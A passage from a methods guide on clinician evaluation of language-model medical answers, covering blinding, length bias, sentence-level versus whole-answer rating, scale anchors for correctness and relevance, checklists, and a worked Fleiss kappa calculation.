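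Style is much harder to hide. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared physicians' answers to 70 real questions about medicines with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. They removed revealing sentences and randomly labelled the answers A and B. To check the blinding, they also measured how often the three evaluators could identify the chatbot's answers. All three preferred the physicians' answers, which may well have been better, since the evaluators also found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. But an evaluator who recognised the chatbot's style could also have marked it down for that. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that style or structure might have revealed which chatbot wrote an answer, as do Zheng and colleagues.

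Raters can't always tell, however, whether a model wrote an answer. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, assessors tried to distinguish medical students' essay answers from Microsoft Copilot's and were right 36 times out of 68 (53%), little better than chance. With so few guesses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 64%. Exam essays may also be harder to tell apart than advice to a colleague, because students and chatbots both write them in a textbook style.

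Blinding may work in one study and fail in another, so each team should test its own. *Can AI Write MCQs?* had participants guess whether a person or ChatGPT had written each exam question after they had finished scoring. Asking earlier would have encouraged them to look for clues. It also helps if raters don't know that they are comparing people with machines. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, the evaluators saw two answers to each question and did not know that one came from a language model.

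Some evidence suggests that knowing the source of an answer makes little difference to how clinicians rate it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated language models' answers with and without knowing their source, and median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 both times. But the two rounds used different questions, and in the unblinded round the physicians had themselves questioned the models, with up to ten prompts per problem.

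The researchers estimated that the study could reliably detect a difference of about half a point, or a quarter of a point if scores varied little. A smaller bias could still change a ranking, since the top two models in Li and colleagues' study were only 0.1 points apart on accuracy. Satisfaction also differs from accuracy, so the result is a weak reason to skip blinding.

### Answer length

An answer's length can also reveal whether a clinician or a model wrote it. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* gave clinicians a suggested length of 150 to 250 words but set no word limit for the language model. Giving both the same limit would remove an obvious clue.

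Raters may give longer answers higher scores even when they don't know the source. The table lists the six models in Li and colleagues' study by average answer length, shortest first.

| Model | Mean length (Chinese characters) | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 971 | 3.18 | 3.75 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 1,094 | 3.60 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 1,535 | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 1,624 | 3.82 | 3.57 |
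| ChatGPT-5.4 | 1,750 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Qwen-3.5-plus | 2,126 | 4.12 | 3.85 |

Completeness almost always rises with length, while accuracy shows no clear pattern. Some of the rise must be genuine, because a longer answer has room for more information. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also assume a long answer is thorough. They suggest counting the clinically relevant points per 100 characters. That would measure concision, so a single useful sentence could score higher than a full explanation. A better measure of completeness would be the number of points an answer covers from a list written in advance.

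### Whole answers or single sentences

Another way to limit the influence of length is to have raters judge one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues tested this in CQA-Eval, using 100 questions that patients had asked on a health platform. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three of the six physicians rated each answer. All six had detailed codebooks with real examples, and had completed two pilot studies in which they had to explain any large disagreements with the others.

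The physicians scored correctness, relevance and communication of risks on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". They scored both whole answers and individual sentences, up to six chosen at random from each answer. They alternated between the two methods in blocks so that neither always came first.

Before calculating agreement, the researchers merged the five points into three: agree, neutral and disagree. They then compared the physicians' scores for each sentence, and separately turned each physician's sentence scores into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risk if any sentence was about risks. The table gives Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly across the scale.

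| Dimension | Whole answers | By sentence (two analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness by sentence and relevance by whole answer, because a rater can check a factual claim on its own but needs the whole answer to see whether it responds to the question. Relevance was defined as whether the answer addresses all the concerns in the question, which may have contributed to the low agreement because a single sentence can rarely address them all.

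Agreement on risks was poor with both methods, probably because the physicians had to think of warnings the answers had left out. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists. With a list of required warnings, raters would check whether each one is present, which is easier than working out what is missing. In the retrieval study by Kim and colleagues, raters agreed more on whether an answer contained a required statement than on whether a statement was true.

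Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds on average, almost twice the 239 seconds needed to rate it as a whole. The physicians also found the sentence instructions harder to follow, although they felt slightly more successful rating this way. To save time, Bologna and colleagues tried using only three of the six sentences. The correlation between scores from three sentences and scores from all six was above 0.8.

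That result is less impressive than it sounds because the three sentences were part of the six. The overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7, even if the scores of different sentences were unrelated. Rating three sentences may be enough to estimate a model's average score, but it is a poor way to find dangerous advice. If one sentence in a seven-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three will miss it 57% of the time.

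The method also changed which answers scored highest. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 and length in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

| Source of answer | Mean length (tokens) | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence | Risks, whole answer | Risks, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
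| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The physicians' answers ranked last on correctness when raters judged whole answers, but first with the other method. They ranked last on relevance with both methods. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and detail for correctness. Length alone is unlikely to explain the change, because GPT-4's answers were only 17% longer than the physicians', and Llama's were much longer than GPT-4's but scored almost the same. The models' style probably also raised their scores.

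The physicians' short answers may also have lost marks for what they left out. A rater can't highlight a missing sentence, so rating by sentence tends to hide omissions. Omissions shouldn't count under Bologna and colleagues' definition of correctness, so 0.99 is probably the fairer score, though it is too generous if correctness includes completeness.

The higher agreement on correctness is less convincing than it looks because Randolph's kappa tends to be high when nearly all the scores are high, and the sentence scores for correctness averaged about 0.97. Suppose two physicians each approved 97% of sentences and chose at random which 3% to mark wrong. They would still match on about 94% of sentences, which gives a Randolph's kappa of about 0.91 on a three-point scale.

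The same rough calculation gives about 0.68 for whole answers, where scores averaged 0.88. Much of the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 could therefore come from the higher scores alone. For relevance, sentences scored lower than whole answers, which would have lowered kappa. The two analyses of the sentence ratings also have different units and numbers of categories, so neither is directly comparable with the whole-answer figure.

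The physicians were, however, more consistent with themselves when they rated whole answers. When they repeated some ratings at the end of the study, they matched their earlier correctness scores 97.2% of the time for whole answers and 86.4% of the time for individual sentences. This is weak evidence because each physician repeated only six answers, but it is a reason not to assume that judging sentences is more reliable.

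The study was also small and covered only primary care, and both models are now old. Bologna and colleagues told the models to keep answers under 270 words. The newer chatbots in Li and colleagues' study averaged about 1,500 Chinese characters per answer, and six random sentences would cover only a small part of an answer that long.

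## Five-point scales for factual correctness and contextual relevance

Clinicians have to turn each judgment into a number, whether they are judging whole answers or single sentences. An anchor is the wording that explains what a number means. If the anchor for a 3 is vague, each rater has to decide what a 3 means, and two clinicians who agree about the medicine can still give different scores.

### Likert items and rating scales

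Rensis Likert developed the Likert scale in 1932, according to *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*. Respondents to a Likert item indicate how far they agree with a statement. Bologna and colleagues used this kind of scale in CQA-Eval, with statements such as "The answer aligns with current medical knowledge".

The anchors on a descriptive rating scale describe the answer itself, for example from "completely incorrect" to "completely correct", rather than the rater's agreement with a statement. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scale to test a system that looks up clinical guidelines and the patient's records, but called it a Likert scale. Tam and colleagues use the name even for scales with only two options. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for scales that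 measure agreement. A reader who sees only "five-point Likert scale" in a paper therefore can't tell whether the raters described the answer or rated their agreement with a statement.

A Likert score can reflect both how wrong the answer is and how sure the rater is. A physician who is certain of one small error and a physician who vaguely suspects a large one might both choose "partially agree". Descriptive anchors are better for factual correctness because they direct the rater's attention to the answer. Likert items suit opinions, such as whether a doctor would be comfortable giving the answer to a patient.

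Raters can still choose a descriptive anchor such as "mostly correct" from a general impression, unless the anchor makes them look for something specific. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people tend to judge text as truer when it is easy to read, and language models write very readable text. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine used Likert scales to judge factual correctness and completeness.

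### When averaging the scores is defensible

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which others. The steps between its ranks don't represent equal differences in hardness.

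Averaging the scores treats the steps between them as equal, which can affect which model ranks higher. Suppose model A gets 70 fives and 30 twos, for a mean of 4.1, while model B gets 100 fours, for a mean of 4.0. If the team thinks the step from "mostly incorrect" (2) to "partly correct" (3) is twice as large as the others and counts each 2 as a 1, model A's mean falls to 3.8 and model B ranks higher.

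A team can check for this problem by comparing the share of each model's answers that scored 5, at least 4, at least 3, and at least 2. If one model's share is at least as high at all four cutoffs, its mean will be at least as high whatever the size of the steps between scores. In the example, model A has more fives but model B has more answers that scored at least 4, so the ranking depends on the size of the steps.

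In practice, averaging often does little harm. Mircioiu and Atkinson (2017), in *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, analysed European pharmacists' ratings with parametric methods, which treat scores as ordinary numbers, and non-parametric methods, which use only their order. With more than 15 responses and similarly shaped distributions, the two nearly always agreed on whether groups differed significantly. *Development of the SWB-HL*, which describes a questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, cites earlier work that found parametric methods appropriate for five-point ratings unless the responses are extremely skewed. That exception matters for grading language models, because good models often get almost nothing but fours and fives.

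Averaging ratings is defensible for comparing models over many answers when the models' scores have similar distributions. It is much harder to defend for one answer with two ratings, since a 5 and a 1 average to 3, "partly correct", which neither rater chose.

### What factual correctness covers

An answer is factually correct if its medical statements are true. Bologna and colleagues add that its certainty should match the evidence and that it shouldn't contradict itself. Certainty matters because "this will cure you" can be false when "this may help" is true.

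Four other qualities are easy to confuse with correctness. This invented question shows how they differ: "I take tablets for high blood pressure, and I've had a blocked nose from a cold for two days. What can I take for it, and how long will it last?"

Completeness is whether an answer includes everything it should. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, can relieve a blocked nose, but an answer that includes only this fact is seriously incomplete for this patient because the drug can also raise blood pressure.

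Guideline concordance measures whether an answer matches an official recommendation. Guidelines in two countries might set different limits on how many days to use a decongestant spray, so an answer could match one guideline but not the other. A team that scores concordance should name the guideline, or raters may each use the one they know.

Currency is whether an answer reflects the latest knowledge. An answer can be accurate but out of date if it correctly describes a drug that still works but is no longer the usual first choice. Only four of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed explicitly assessed currency, and one of those four defined accuracy to include both currency and agreement with guidelines.

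Harm depends on what could happen if the patient followed the advice. The false claim that pseudoephedrine is an antihistamine would probably hurt nobody, but the true statement that it unblocks noses could lead this patient to take a drug that raises their blood pressure.

### What contextual relevance covers

A contextually relevant answer responds to the patient's question and fits the patient's circumstances. Yang and colleagues list these criteria separately, as query-response alignment and contextual appropriateness. Tam and colleagues define relevance only by whether the answer addresses the question and leaves out unnecessary information. Under that definition, an answer that recommends pseudoephedrine could get full marks for relevance even if the drug is unsuitable for the patient.

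The table gives three possible answers to the question about the blocked nose.

| Answer | Are its main claims true? | Does it answer the question? | Does it fit this patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Viruses cause colds. Washing your hands helps to stop them spreading." | Yes | No | Nothing in it applies to the patient's problem |
| "Avoid decongestant tablets, which can raise your blood pressure. Take an antibiotic instead. It will kill the virus and clear your nose by tomorrow." | No, because antibiotics don't kill viruses | Yes | It takes the blood pressure into account |
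| "Pseudoephedrine tablets can unblock your nose. Most colds get better within two weeks." | Yes | Yes | No, because pseudoephedrine can raise blood pressure |

Some clinicians would reasonably call the pseudoephedrine answer incorrect because it is bad advice for this patient, so the codebook needs a rule for what counts as incorrect. One option is to judge correctness by whether each statement is true as written, and count unsuitable advice under contextual relevance. Under that rule, if the answer had added "these tablets are safe for you", the correctness score would fall too, because that statement would be false.

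An answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold gives advice that would suit no one with that illness, so a rater might mark it down for both correctness and relevance. To avoid counting the same mistake twice, raters can score relevance as if the answer's medical claims were true.

### Anchors in three studies

*BANTMEDQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted online. Two general practitioners compared each answer with a doctor's reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The table converts these scores to the usual 1 to 5 scale and shortens the longer anchors.

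Kabak and colleagues give the wording of only the top and bottom points of the scale their physicians used. The middle three anchors in their column come from the instructions for a language model that scored the same system's answers.

| Score | Kabak and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues | Bologna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely correct, accurate and factual | Same meaning as the reference | Agree |
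| 4 | Mostly correct | Minor differences only | Partially agree |
| 3 | Somewhat correct | Some correct elements, significant errors | Neutral |
| 2 | Mostly incorrect | Some relevant content, but largely wrong | Partially disagree |
| 1 | Completely incorrect, inaccurate or not factual | Wrong or irrelevant | Disagree |

Ahmed and colleagues' anchors are the most informative because each middle point describes the kind of fault to look for. Even so, the two doctors gave the same score to only 62.5% of answers, although their scores were within one point for 93.8%. This may be partly because the anchors don't define the boundary between a "minor difference" and a "significant error".

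Ahmed and colleagues' reference answers averaged only about 32 words, so a model could make a true and useful statement that the reference didn't include. The wording "same meaning as the reference" doesn't specify whether raters should reward that statement, ignore it or mark it down.

### Common faults

An ambiguous midpoint is probably the easiest fault to spot. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), medical professionals rated clinical accuracy on a scale with "neutral" in the middle. A neutral rating could mean that the answer was half right, or that the rater didn't know or had no strong view. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) used "neutral or partially acceptable" as the midpoint for quality and "moderate or uncertain risk" for risk. Raters could choose the latter because they judged the output moderately risky or just because they needed more information.

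Midpoints are hard to use consistently, even when they are well worded. Elangovan and colleagues report that people repeat their own ratings less consistently in the middle of a scale than at the ends. Much of their evidence comes from research on recommendation systems, where people rate items such as films, so clinicians may be more consistent. The finding is still a good reason to describe the midpoint carefully.

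Some scales also combine more than one quality in a single score. Kabak and colleagues wanted their physicians' ratings to measure factual correctness, clarity, clinical relevance and adherence to guidelines, although the published anchors mention only correctness. The physicians marked 12% of the answers as "lacking specific actionable insights" even though they were accurate. Those answers deserved a 5 under the anchors but a lower score under the study's aims. Ahmed and colleagues' bottom anchor, "wrong or irrelevant", has a similar fault, since the hand-washing answer would receive the same score as an answer full of false claims.

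Many scales leave intermediate points undefined. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), raters scored answers to psychiatric questions from 1 ("low") to 5 ("high"). *Skill-Augmented AI Agents* defined only points 1, 4 and 7 of its seven-point scale. Yang and colleagues found that some studies reported difficulty telling neighbouring points apart, and Tam and colleagues recommend defining every point.

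Scores may also cluster at 4 and 5. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians rated labels that language models had attached to health questions, and the mean scores were between 4.84 and 4.90 out of 5. The researchers argue that the labels were good, because half the sample came from cases where the models had disagreed and the physicians gave scores of 3 or less in 3% to 7% of judgments. This is a fair defence, but scores that high leave little room to show that one model is better than another.

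When scores crowd at four and five, a team can test whether the answers are good or the raters are lenient by planting errors in a few answers. If those answers also get fours and fives, the problem is the scale or the raters. If they get low scores, the team probably needs harder questions.

The most serious fault is that a good overall score can hide a dangerous error. If 99 answers get a 5 and one potentially fatal answer gets a 1, the mean is 4.96. A rater may also give a 4 to a single answer that contains nine true sentences and one wrong dose.

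Ahmed and colleagues required raters to give the "lowest score tiers" to any answer with harmful medication advice, invented clinical information or a missed warning sign that called for urgent referral. This stops good writing from making up for a dangerous mistake. But "tiers" is plural, so one rater might choose the lowest score and another the second lowest. The rule also mixes harm with correctness, because an answer with no false statements can get a low score for missing a warning sign. A separate yes-no question about danger would keep the two apart and let the team report the number of dangerous answers directly.

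### An illustrative scale for each dimension

Good anchors describe something raters can observe. In the psychiatry study, a psychiatrist looked for phrases such as "ask your doctor" to record whether each answer referred the patient to a doctor. Raters would rarely disagree about whether such a phrase is present. It is harder to decide whether the referral was appropriate, and most useful anchors require some medical judgment of this kind.

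The two scales below are illustrative and have not been validated. For factual correctness, the rater first identifies the answer's main point and decides whether it is true, then checks the other medical statements, ignoring omissions.

| Score | Test for factual correctness | Example for the blocked nose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The main point is true, and no other medical statement is false | Recommends a saline spray and explains that pseudoephedrine can raise blood pressure |
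| 4 | The main point is true, and correcting the false statements would not change what the patient does | Also calls pseudoephedrine an antihistamine |
| 3 | The main point is true, but correcting a false statement would change what the patient does | Recommends a saline spray, but adds that decongestant sprays are safe to use for months |
| 2 | The main point is false, but at least one other medical statement is true | Recommends an antibiotic to kill the virus, but correctly warns about decongestant tablets |
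| 1 | Every medical statement is false | Says only that an antibiotic will kill the virus |

When scoring contextual relevance, the rater assumes the medical claims are true and considers only the circumstances the patient mentioned. Otherwise, one rater might imagine a patient with kidney disease while another imagines a healthy one.

| Score | Test for contextual relevance | Example for the blocked nose |
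|---|---|---|
| 5 | Answers every part of the question, takes account of every circumstance that matters and includes nothing unrelated | Recommends a saline spray because of the blood pressure and says how long colds last |
| 4 | Answers the main question and takes account of every circumstance that matters, but misses a smaller part of the question or includes unrelated material | Gives the same advice but doesn't say how long colds last |
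| 3 | Answers the main question with suitable advice, but ignores a circumstance that matters | Recommends a saline spray without mentioning blood pressure |
| 2 | Answers the main question, but the advice conflicts with a circumstance the patient mentioned | Recommends pseudoephedrine |
| 1 | Does not answer the main question | Explains how to stop colds spreading |

On these scales, the hand-washing answer gets 5 for correctness and 1 for relevance, the antibiotic answer gets 2 and 5, and the pseudoephedrine answer gets 5 and 2. If the team averaged the two dimensions, the last two answers would both get 3.5, although one needs factual corrections and the other needs to account for the patient's blood pressure.

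Clinicians could still disagree about whether an error "would change what the patient does", or which circumstances matter, but these are specific disagreements that the team can settle with an example in the codebook. The scales also don't measure danger. An answer with a fatal dosing error could still get a 3 for correctness if its main point is true, so raters would need the separate yes-no question as well.

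One weakness of the relevance scale is that it combines both parts of contextual relevance into one number. The order of the tests makes each individual score interpretable, but an average of 3 could come from many generic answers or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. A team with enough rating time could score the two parts separately.

### More points, fewer points or yes-no criteria

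A three-point scale is quicker to learn and gives raters fewer boundaries between scores to disagree about. Bologna and colleagues merged their five points into three because they found that distinguishing "agree" from "partially agree", for example, added variability without adding value. With three points, however, an answer that misclassifies a drug may get the same score as one that gets the dose wrong. The middle point also has to be defined as carefully as on a longer scale. In the psychiatry study, psychiatrists chose between "disagree", "unsure" and "agree", so the middle score measured their confidence instead of the answer's quality.

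Four- and six-point scales have no midpoint, so raters have to decide whether an answer is more right than wrong. They can't choose a 3 to avoid the decision, but they also have to pick a side when an answer is truly mixed. Four points can work well for correctness, for example with anchors for no errors, minor errors, serious errors and a false main point. A team could merge the bottom two points of the five-point correctness scale above with little loss, since both describe an answer with a false main point.

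Clinicians can record finer differences on a scale with seven or more points, but only if they can see those differences. If a team can't write an observable test that separates a 7 from an 8, the choice between them will mostly reflect each clinician's habits. Adding points is therefore a poor way to fix a scale on which too many answers score near the top.

Yes-no criteria replace the general score with a list of specific checks, such as "warns that decongestant tablets can raise blood pressure". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, reports that Mallinar and colleagues significantly improved agreement by splitting broad rating scales into yes-no criteria. The survey also covers HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 yes-no criteria written by physicians. Elangovan and colleagues recommend a similar method for completeness, in which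 raters check for individual facts and a computer adds them up.

Raters can disagree even on a yes-no scale, as Philipp and colleagues' physicians did over "correct" and "incorrect". Agreement depends a lot on how specific the criterion is. Doctors checking Ahmed and colleagues' reference answers gave a 0 to any that were incorrect, irrelevant or incomplete, so a 0 alone doesn't show which fault the doctor found. Two doctors rated each of 2,000 answers. Both accepted 1,804 and both rejected four, but they disagreed about the other 192.

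*ClinConsensus* (2026) used much narrower criteria, with up to 30 for each answer to a Chinese clinical case. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, marked each criterion as met or not met. Agreement was substantial but uneven. The answers that were hard to grade were often broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. If an answer only advises the patient to "see a doctor if things get worse", one physician may decide that it covers emergencies and another may not. The codebook should state whether an implied warning counts.

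Checklists also take more work. If five clinicians each checked 300 answers against 30 criteria, they would make 45,000 decisions, whereas rating the answers for one dimension on a five-point scale would take 1,500. Someone has to write the criteria for every question, and a list written in advance can't include every false statement a model might make.

A simple total can hide a dangerous fault, because an answer that meets 29 of 30 criteria scores 97% even if it omits the only warning that matters. Evaluators can give that criterion more weight or report it separately. They can also deduct points for errors, as the SedarEval method does. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, keeping credits and deductions separate distinguishes a correct answer that loses points for an error from an incorrect answer that earns partial credit.

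## How Fleiss kappa is calculated

Some clinicians will give the same score by chance, even when the scale is carefully worded. Fleiss kappa compares how often the clinicians agreed with how often they would agree by chance alone. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand for a small study, and knowing how it works makes it easier to spot a published kappa that can't be right.

### Why raw agreement needs correcting

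Two clinicians who pick scores from 1 to 5 at random, without reading the answers, will still match on about 20% of them. If they choose at random between "correct" and "incorrect", they will match on about 50%. Raw agreement of 70% is therefore a much better result on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) credit William Scott with pointing out that raw agreement favours scales with few categories.

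Raters match by chance even more often when they use some scores much more than others. Two clinicians who each give a 5 to a random 80% of answers and a 4 to the rest will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a textbook chapter, gives a more extreme example, in which two radiologists each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal, with no overlap. They agree that the other 190 (95%) are normal, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about −0.03.

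The correction can also be large in less contrived data. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* tabulates two classifications of 366 cases as poor, fair, good or excellent. The two classifications matched in 44% of cases, but 36% would have matched by chance, so kappa was only 0.13.

Chance agreement is how often two scores would match if someone drew them at random from all the scores in the study, regardless of which answers they belonged to. The term doesn't imply that clinicians guess. If clinicians' scores match no more often than this baseline, they carry no shared information about which answers are better.

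### From two raters to many

Kappa coefficients have the same basic form:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is how far it would have exceeded chance if they had agreed on everything.

Scott's pi (1955) and Cohen's kappa (1960) both apply this formula to two raters but calculate Pₑ differently. Scott pooled the two raters' scores to find how often each category appeared overall, whereas Cohen used a separate distribution of scores for each rater.

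Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose two clinicians judge 100 answers. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and the first accepts the remaining 20 while the second rejects them. Their observed agreement is 0.80. The first clinician accepted 80% and the second 60%, so Cohen's expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, which gives a kappa of 0.55. Scott's method uses the average acceptance rate of 70%, which gives an expected agreement of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and a pi of 0.52.

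Cohen's kappa is never lower than Scott's pi on the same data, because it estimates chance agreement from each rater's own rating frequencies, and raters whose frequencies differ are expected to agree less often by chance. For a panel, Scott's approach is arguably better, because a difference in strictness is a real disagreement about the answers and there is little reason to adjust for it.

Joseph Fleiss, an American biostatistician, extended the method to more than two raters in 1971 and called his coefficient a generalised kappa. He pooled the scores, as Scott had, so with two raters his formula gives Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, as Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*. Zapf and colleagues avoid the usual name for this reason and write "Fleiss' K", while *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) uses "multi-π". Many guides still describe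 the coefficient as an extension of Cohen's. For example, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, says that it "generalises Cohen's κ to multiple annotators". The usual name does little harm if readers don't expect Fleiss kappa and Cohen's kappa to be identical for the same two raters.

### What the method requires

Fleiss kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, but the ratings don't have to come from the same people. Fleiss's example used diagnoses of 30 psychiatric patients. The R Project's *Psychiatric diagnoses provided by different raters* lists the diagnoses as depression, personality disorder, schizophrenia, neurosis and other. According to the notes on *diagnoses*, another copy of the data, between six and ten psychiatrists from a pool of 43 had diagnosed each patient. Fleiss randomly discarded diagnoses until every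 patient had exactly six. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* gives the kappa for these data as 0.43.

Discarding extra ratings is fairly harmless, but dropping every answer with a missing rating can distort the result. Zapf and colleagues simulated studies with 100 items and deleted ratings at random. Fleiss kappa was almost unaffected when 10% of the ratings were missing, but it was about a quarter too low when half were missing, because very few items still had a complete set.

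Each rater must also choose exactly one category per answer. A clinician can't record "3 or 4", and a form on which raters tick every fault they notice doesn't fit the formula. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) presents a version of Fleiss kappa for such forms.

The ratings should be independent, meaning that no clinician's score influences another's. Kappa can't show whether they were. If one clinician reads out each score and four colleagues copy it, kappa will be perfect even though the scores reflect only one clinician's opinion.

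A fourth condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the raters should be randomly selected from a larger population, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises. Hardly any clinician panel meets this condition, and many research teams calculate Fleiss kappa for a fixed panel of colleagues anyway. The calculation still works, but the result describes agreement among those raters only.

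Fleiss kappa ignores the order of the scores, so a 4 and a 5 count as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. A team that wants to account for the distance between scores can use a weighted coefficient instead.

### The formulas

Let N be the number of answers and n the number of ratings for each answer. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of clinicians who gave answer i the score j. For example, if four clinicians gave the third answer a 5, then n₃₅ = 4.

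The agreement on one answer is the share of rater pairs who gave it the same score:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The symbol Σⱼ means "add up over every possible score". Five clinicians form ten pairs. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each direction, in both the numerator and the denominator, so the doubling cancels out.

The observed agreement is the average over all the answers:

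P = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ

To find the expected agreement, the team first calculates the share of all ratings that fell on each score:

pⱼ = (1/Nn) Σᵢ nᵢⱼ

If two ratings were random draws from this pool, the chance that both were a 5 would be p₅ × p₅. Adding the same product for every score gives the total chance of a match:

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

The last step is to put P and Pₑ into the formula for kappa.

Anyone copying these formulas from a paper should check what each letter stands for. James uses N for the number of raters in one formula and the number of items in the next. With ten answers and five raters, using N = 10 in both formulas would give an agreement of 0.22 for an answer that all five clinicians graded the same. The correct value is 1, so a unanimous answer is a useful way to test a spreadsheet.

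### Ten answers and five clinicians

In this invented example, five clinicians score ten answers for factual correctness. The middle columns show how many clinicians chose each score.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Matching pairs, out of 10 | Pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
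| A5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| A8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 70 | 7.0 |

For A3, four clinicians gave a 5 and one gave a 4, so P₃ = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20 = 0.6. The one different score lowers P₃ from 1 to 0.6 because four of the ten pairs of clinicians include the person who gave it. The ten values of Pᵢ add up to 7.0, so their mean, P, is 0.70.

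There are 50 ratings in all. Dividing the column totals by 50 gives shares of 0.08, 0.14, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.38. The expected agreement is the sum of their squares:

Pₑ = 0.0064 + 0.0196 + 0.0400 + 0.0400 + 0.1444 = 0.2504

Kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.70 − 0.2504) / (1 − 0.2504) = 0.4496 / 0.7496 = 0.60

The same result can be found by counting pairs. Of the 100 pairs in the table, 70 matched. Chance would have produced about 25 matches, so the clinicians could have matched on at most 75 more pairs than chance. They matched on 45 more, which is 60% of 75. A kappa of 0.60 is this share of the possible improvement over chance, not the percentage of pairs on which the clinicians agreed, which was 70%.

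In a study with only 50 ratings, changing one rating can noticeably change kappa. If one of the five clinicians had given A7 a 4 instead of a 3, kappa would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.55.

A much more serious change has almost no effect on kappa. Suppose the two clinicians who gave A10 a 2 had given it a 5. Three clinicians would then have given the answer the worst possible grade and two the best. The number of matching pairs would stay the same, and kappa would fall only from 0.60 to 0.59, because the column totals change slightly. A doctor would worry far more about the second case than the first, so a team should always look at the table as well as the coefficient.

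### One, zero and below zero

Kappa is 1 when all the clinicians agree on every answer and use at least two different scores across the study. If they gave every answer a 5, the observed and expected agreement would both be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero, so kappa would be undefined. If they gave nearly every answer a 5, kappa could be very low despite high raw agreement, which is known as the prevalence effect.

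A kappa of 0 means that the clinicians' scores matched as often as random draws from their pooled scores would, and a negative value means they matched less often. Values slightly below zero are usually noise, but a clearly negative value suggests systematic disagreement.

Suppose three of five clinicians give every answer a 5 and the other two give every answer a 4, regardless of its content. On each answer, four of the ten pairs of grades match, so P = 0.40. The shares of 5s and 4s are 0.6 and 0.4, so Pₑ = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.40 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.25.

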